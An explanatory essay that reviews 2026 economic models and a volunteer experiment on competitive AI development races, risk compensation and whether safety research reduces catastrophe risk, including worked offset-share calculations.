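In September 2026, leaders of several American AI companies spoke in favour of "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety research can catch up. Two models from that autumn are about whether competing firms would slow down.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while the safe level of capability rises steadily at a speed below 1. If either firm exceeds the safe level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms may pace themselves, race, or do either depending on what each expects of the other.

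Their formulas imply that two kinds of safety research have opposite effects. Suppose that a firm's profit grows by a factor of *e*² for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a factor of *e* for each unit of its rival's, and that the safe level rises at half the firms' top speed. If going above the safe level brings a constant danger of 1.2 disasters per period, pacing (keeping to the safe level, which carries no risk) is an equilibrium and racing is not. If researchers cut the danger to 0.4, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and two firms that race have a 33 percent chance of disaster in the first period alone. But if researchers also make the safe level rise at 0.9 of top speed, pacing is an equilibrium again and racing is not.

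Safety work can encourage a race if it makes recklessness less deadly. Work that lets firms advance safely almost as fast as they could recklessly instead reduces what they gain from racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers, from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers that race finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

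Developers race in this model because the first to arrive wins a larger prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize before the second cause closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. Competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal. That average falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

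The model also gives a rare estimate of an offset share for AI. Suppose a regulator makes every developer raise its spending on safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Gan reports that the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The paper's equations imply that it would have fallen to about 46 percent if developers had kept half of their computing power in capability research. The higher figure matches what happens if they put everything they have left into it, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. The offset share is then:

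1 − (75 − 53.6) ÷ (75 − 46) ≈ 0.26

The developers offset about a quarter of the safety gain by taking computing power from their customers and using it to develop AI faster. A limit on speed would prevent this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but does not limit speed.

There is little reason to trust the exact figures. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how strongly developers respond to competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. No choice would reproduce that speed if the race took less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent.

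### An AI race with volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 volunteers online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each volunteer played a company in a technology race and chose "safe" or "unsafe" development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

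The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for those who chose that option less often. Unlike the disasters in the models, a setback did not hurt the other player.

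On average, players chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

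Participants chose the unsafe option significantly more often at the 10 percent risk level than at the two higher levels. But the researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Nationality did not significantly predict choices, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The effect of the risk level is no longer significant in the analysis that controls for nationality and other characteristics.

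The rival's last move had the clearest influence. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. In a fuller analysis, they were less likely to do so if both players had just chosen safe, but this was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimate is in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

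These figures also allow a rough test of risk compensation, if the drop in maximum risk from 90 to 10 percent is treated as a safety improvement. If players had kept making unsafe choices 56.4 percent of the time, a winner's average chance of a setback would have fallen from about 51 percent to 5.6 percent. Because players took more risks, it fell to 6.4 percent, so the offset share is only about 0.02. This calculation ignores the difference between winners and losers, but a better one is unlikely to make the offset large.

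The game's rules partly explain why the offset was so small. Players already chose the unsafe option more than half the time, and nobody could move faster than one and a half steps a round. They therefore had little room to respond to a safety improvement, as is also true of a company close to its performance boundary. A game in which players could choose any speed might produce a larger offset.

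Experiments with volunteers can show that a pattern of behaviour can arise without hostility, ideology or corporate governance. In this game, people who would never meet copied each other's risky choices for a prize of £2. The results do not show how strongly a company with billions of dollars at stake, or a state that fears for its survival, would respond. Companies also have safety staff, regulators and reputations, and they decide over months rather than within two minutes. The experiment also did not test whether competition causes risky behaviour, because every player had a rival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that such experiments and models apply to real development only as far as their assumptions do, and that liability or the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

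### Whether safety research still lowers risk

Safety research probably still reduces risk on balance. Developers would fully offset its gains only if they were holding back a great deal for safety reasons and would gain a great deal by going further. A reader who replied to *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers were holding back at all. If they are already going as fast as they can, they can't offset safety gains by speeding up.

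That argument has weakened, since Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026 until they had better safeguards. But these delays lasted weeks or months, which suggests that both companies were still fairly close to their top speed. Developers also need time to build and release something more dangerous, and until they do, everyone benefits from the safety improvement. Partly because of this lag, *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that the offset is probably only partial in most cases.

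Safety research can also make developers more cautious. Tests that reveal a danger give them a reason to slow down and help rivals agree on how large the danger is. Without such agreement, the developer that most underestimates the risk is likely to be the one that presses ahead.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make a powerful technology much safer, because a small improvement might only lead states to use it. But researchers would have to know whether states were really holding back. If states were already using the technology, withholding the results would leave it more dangerous than necessary. It is less risky to work on systems that developers will release anyway, because making those safer helps immediately and does less to tempt a developer into releasing a more dangerous model it has kept back.
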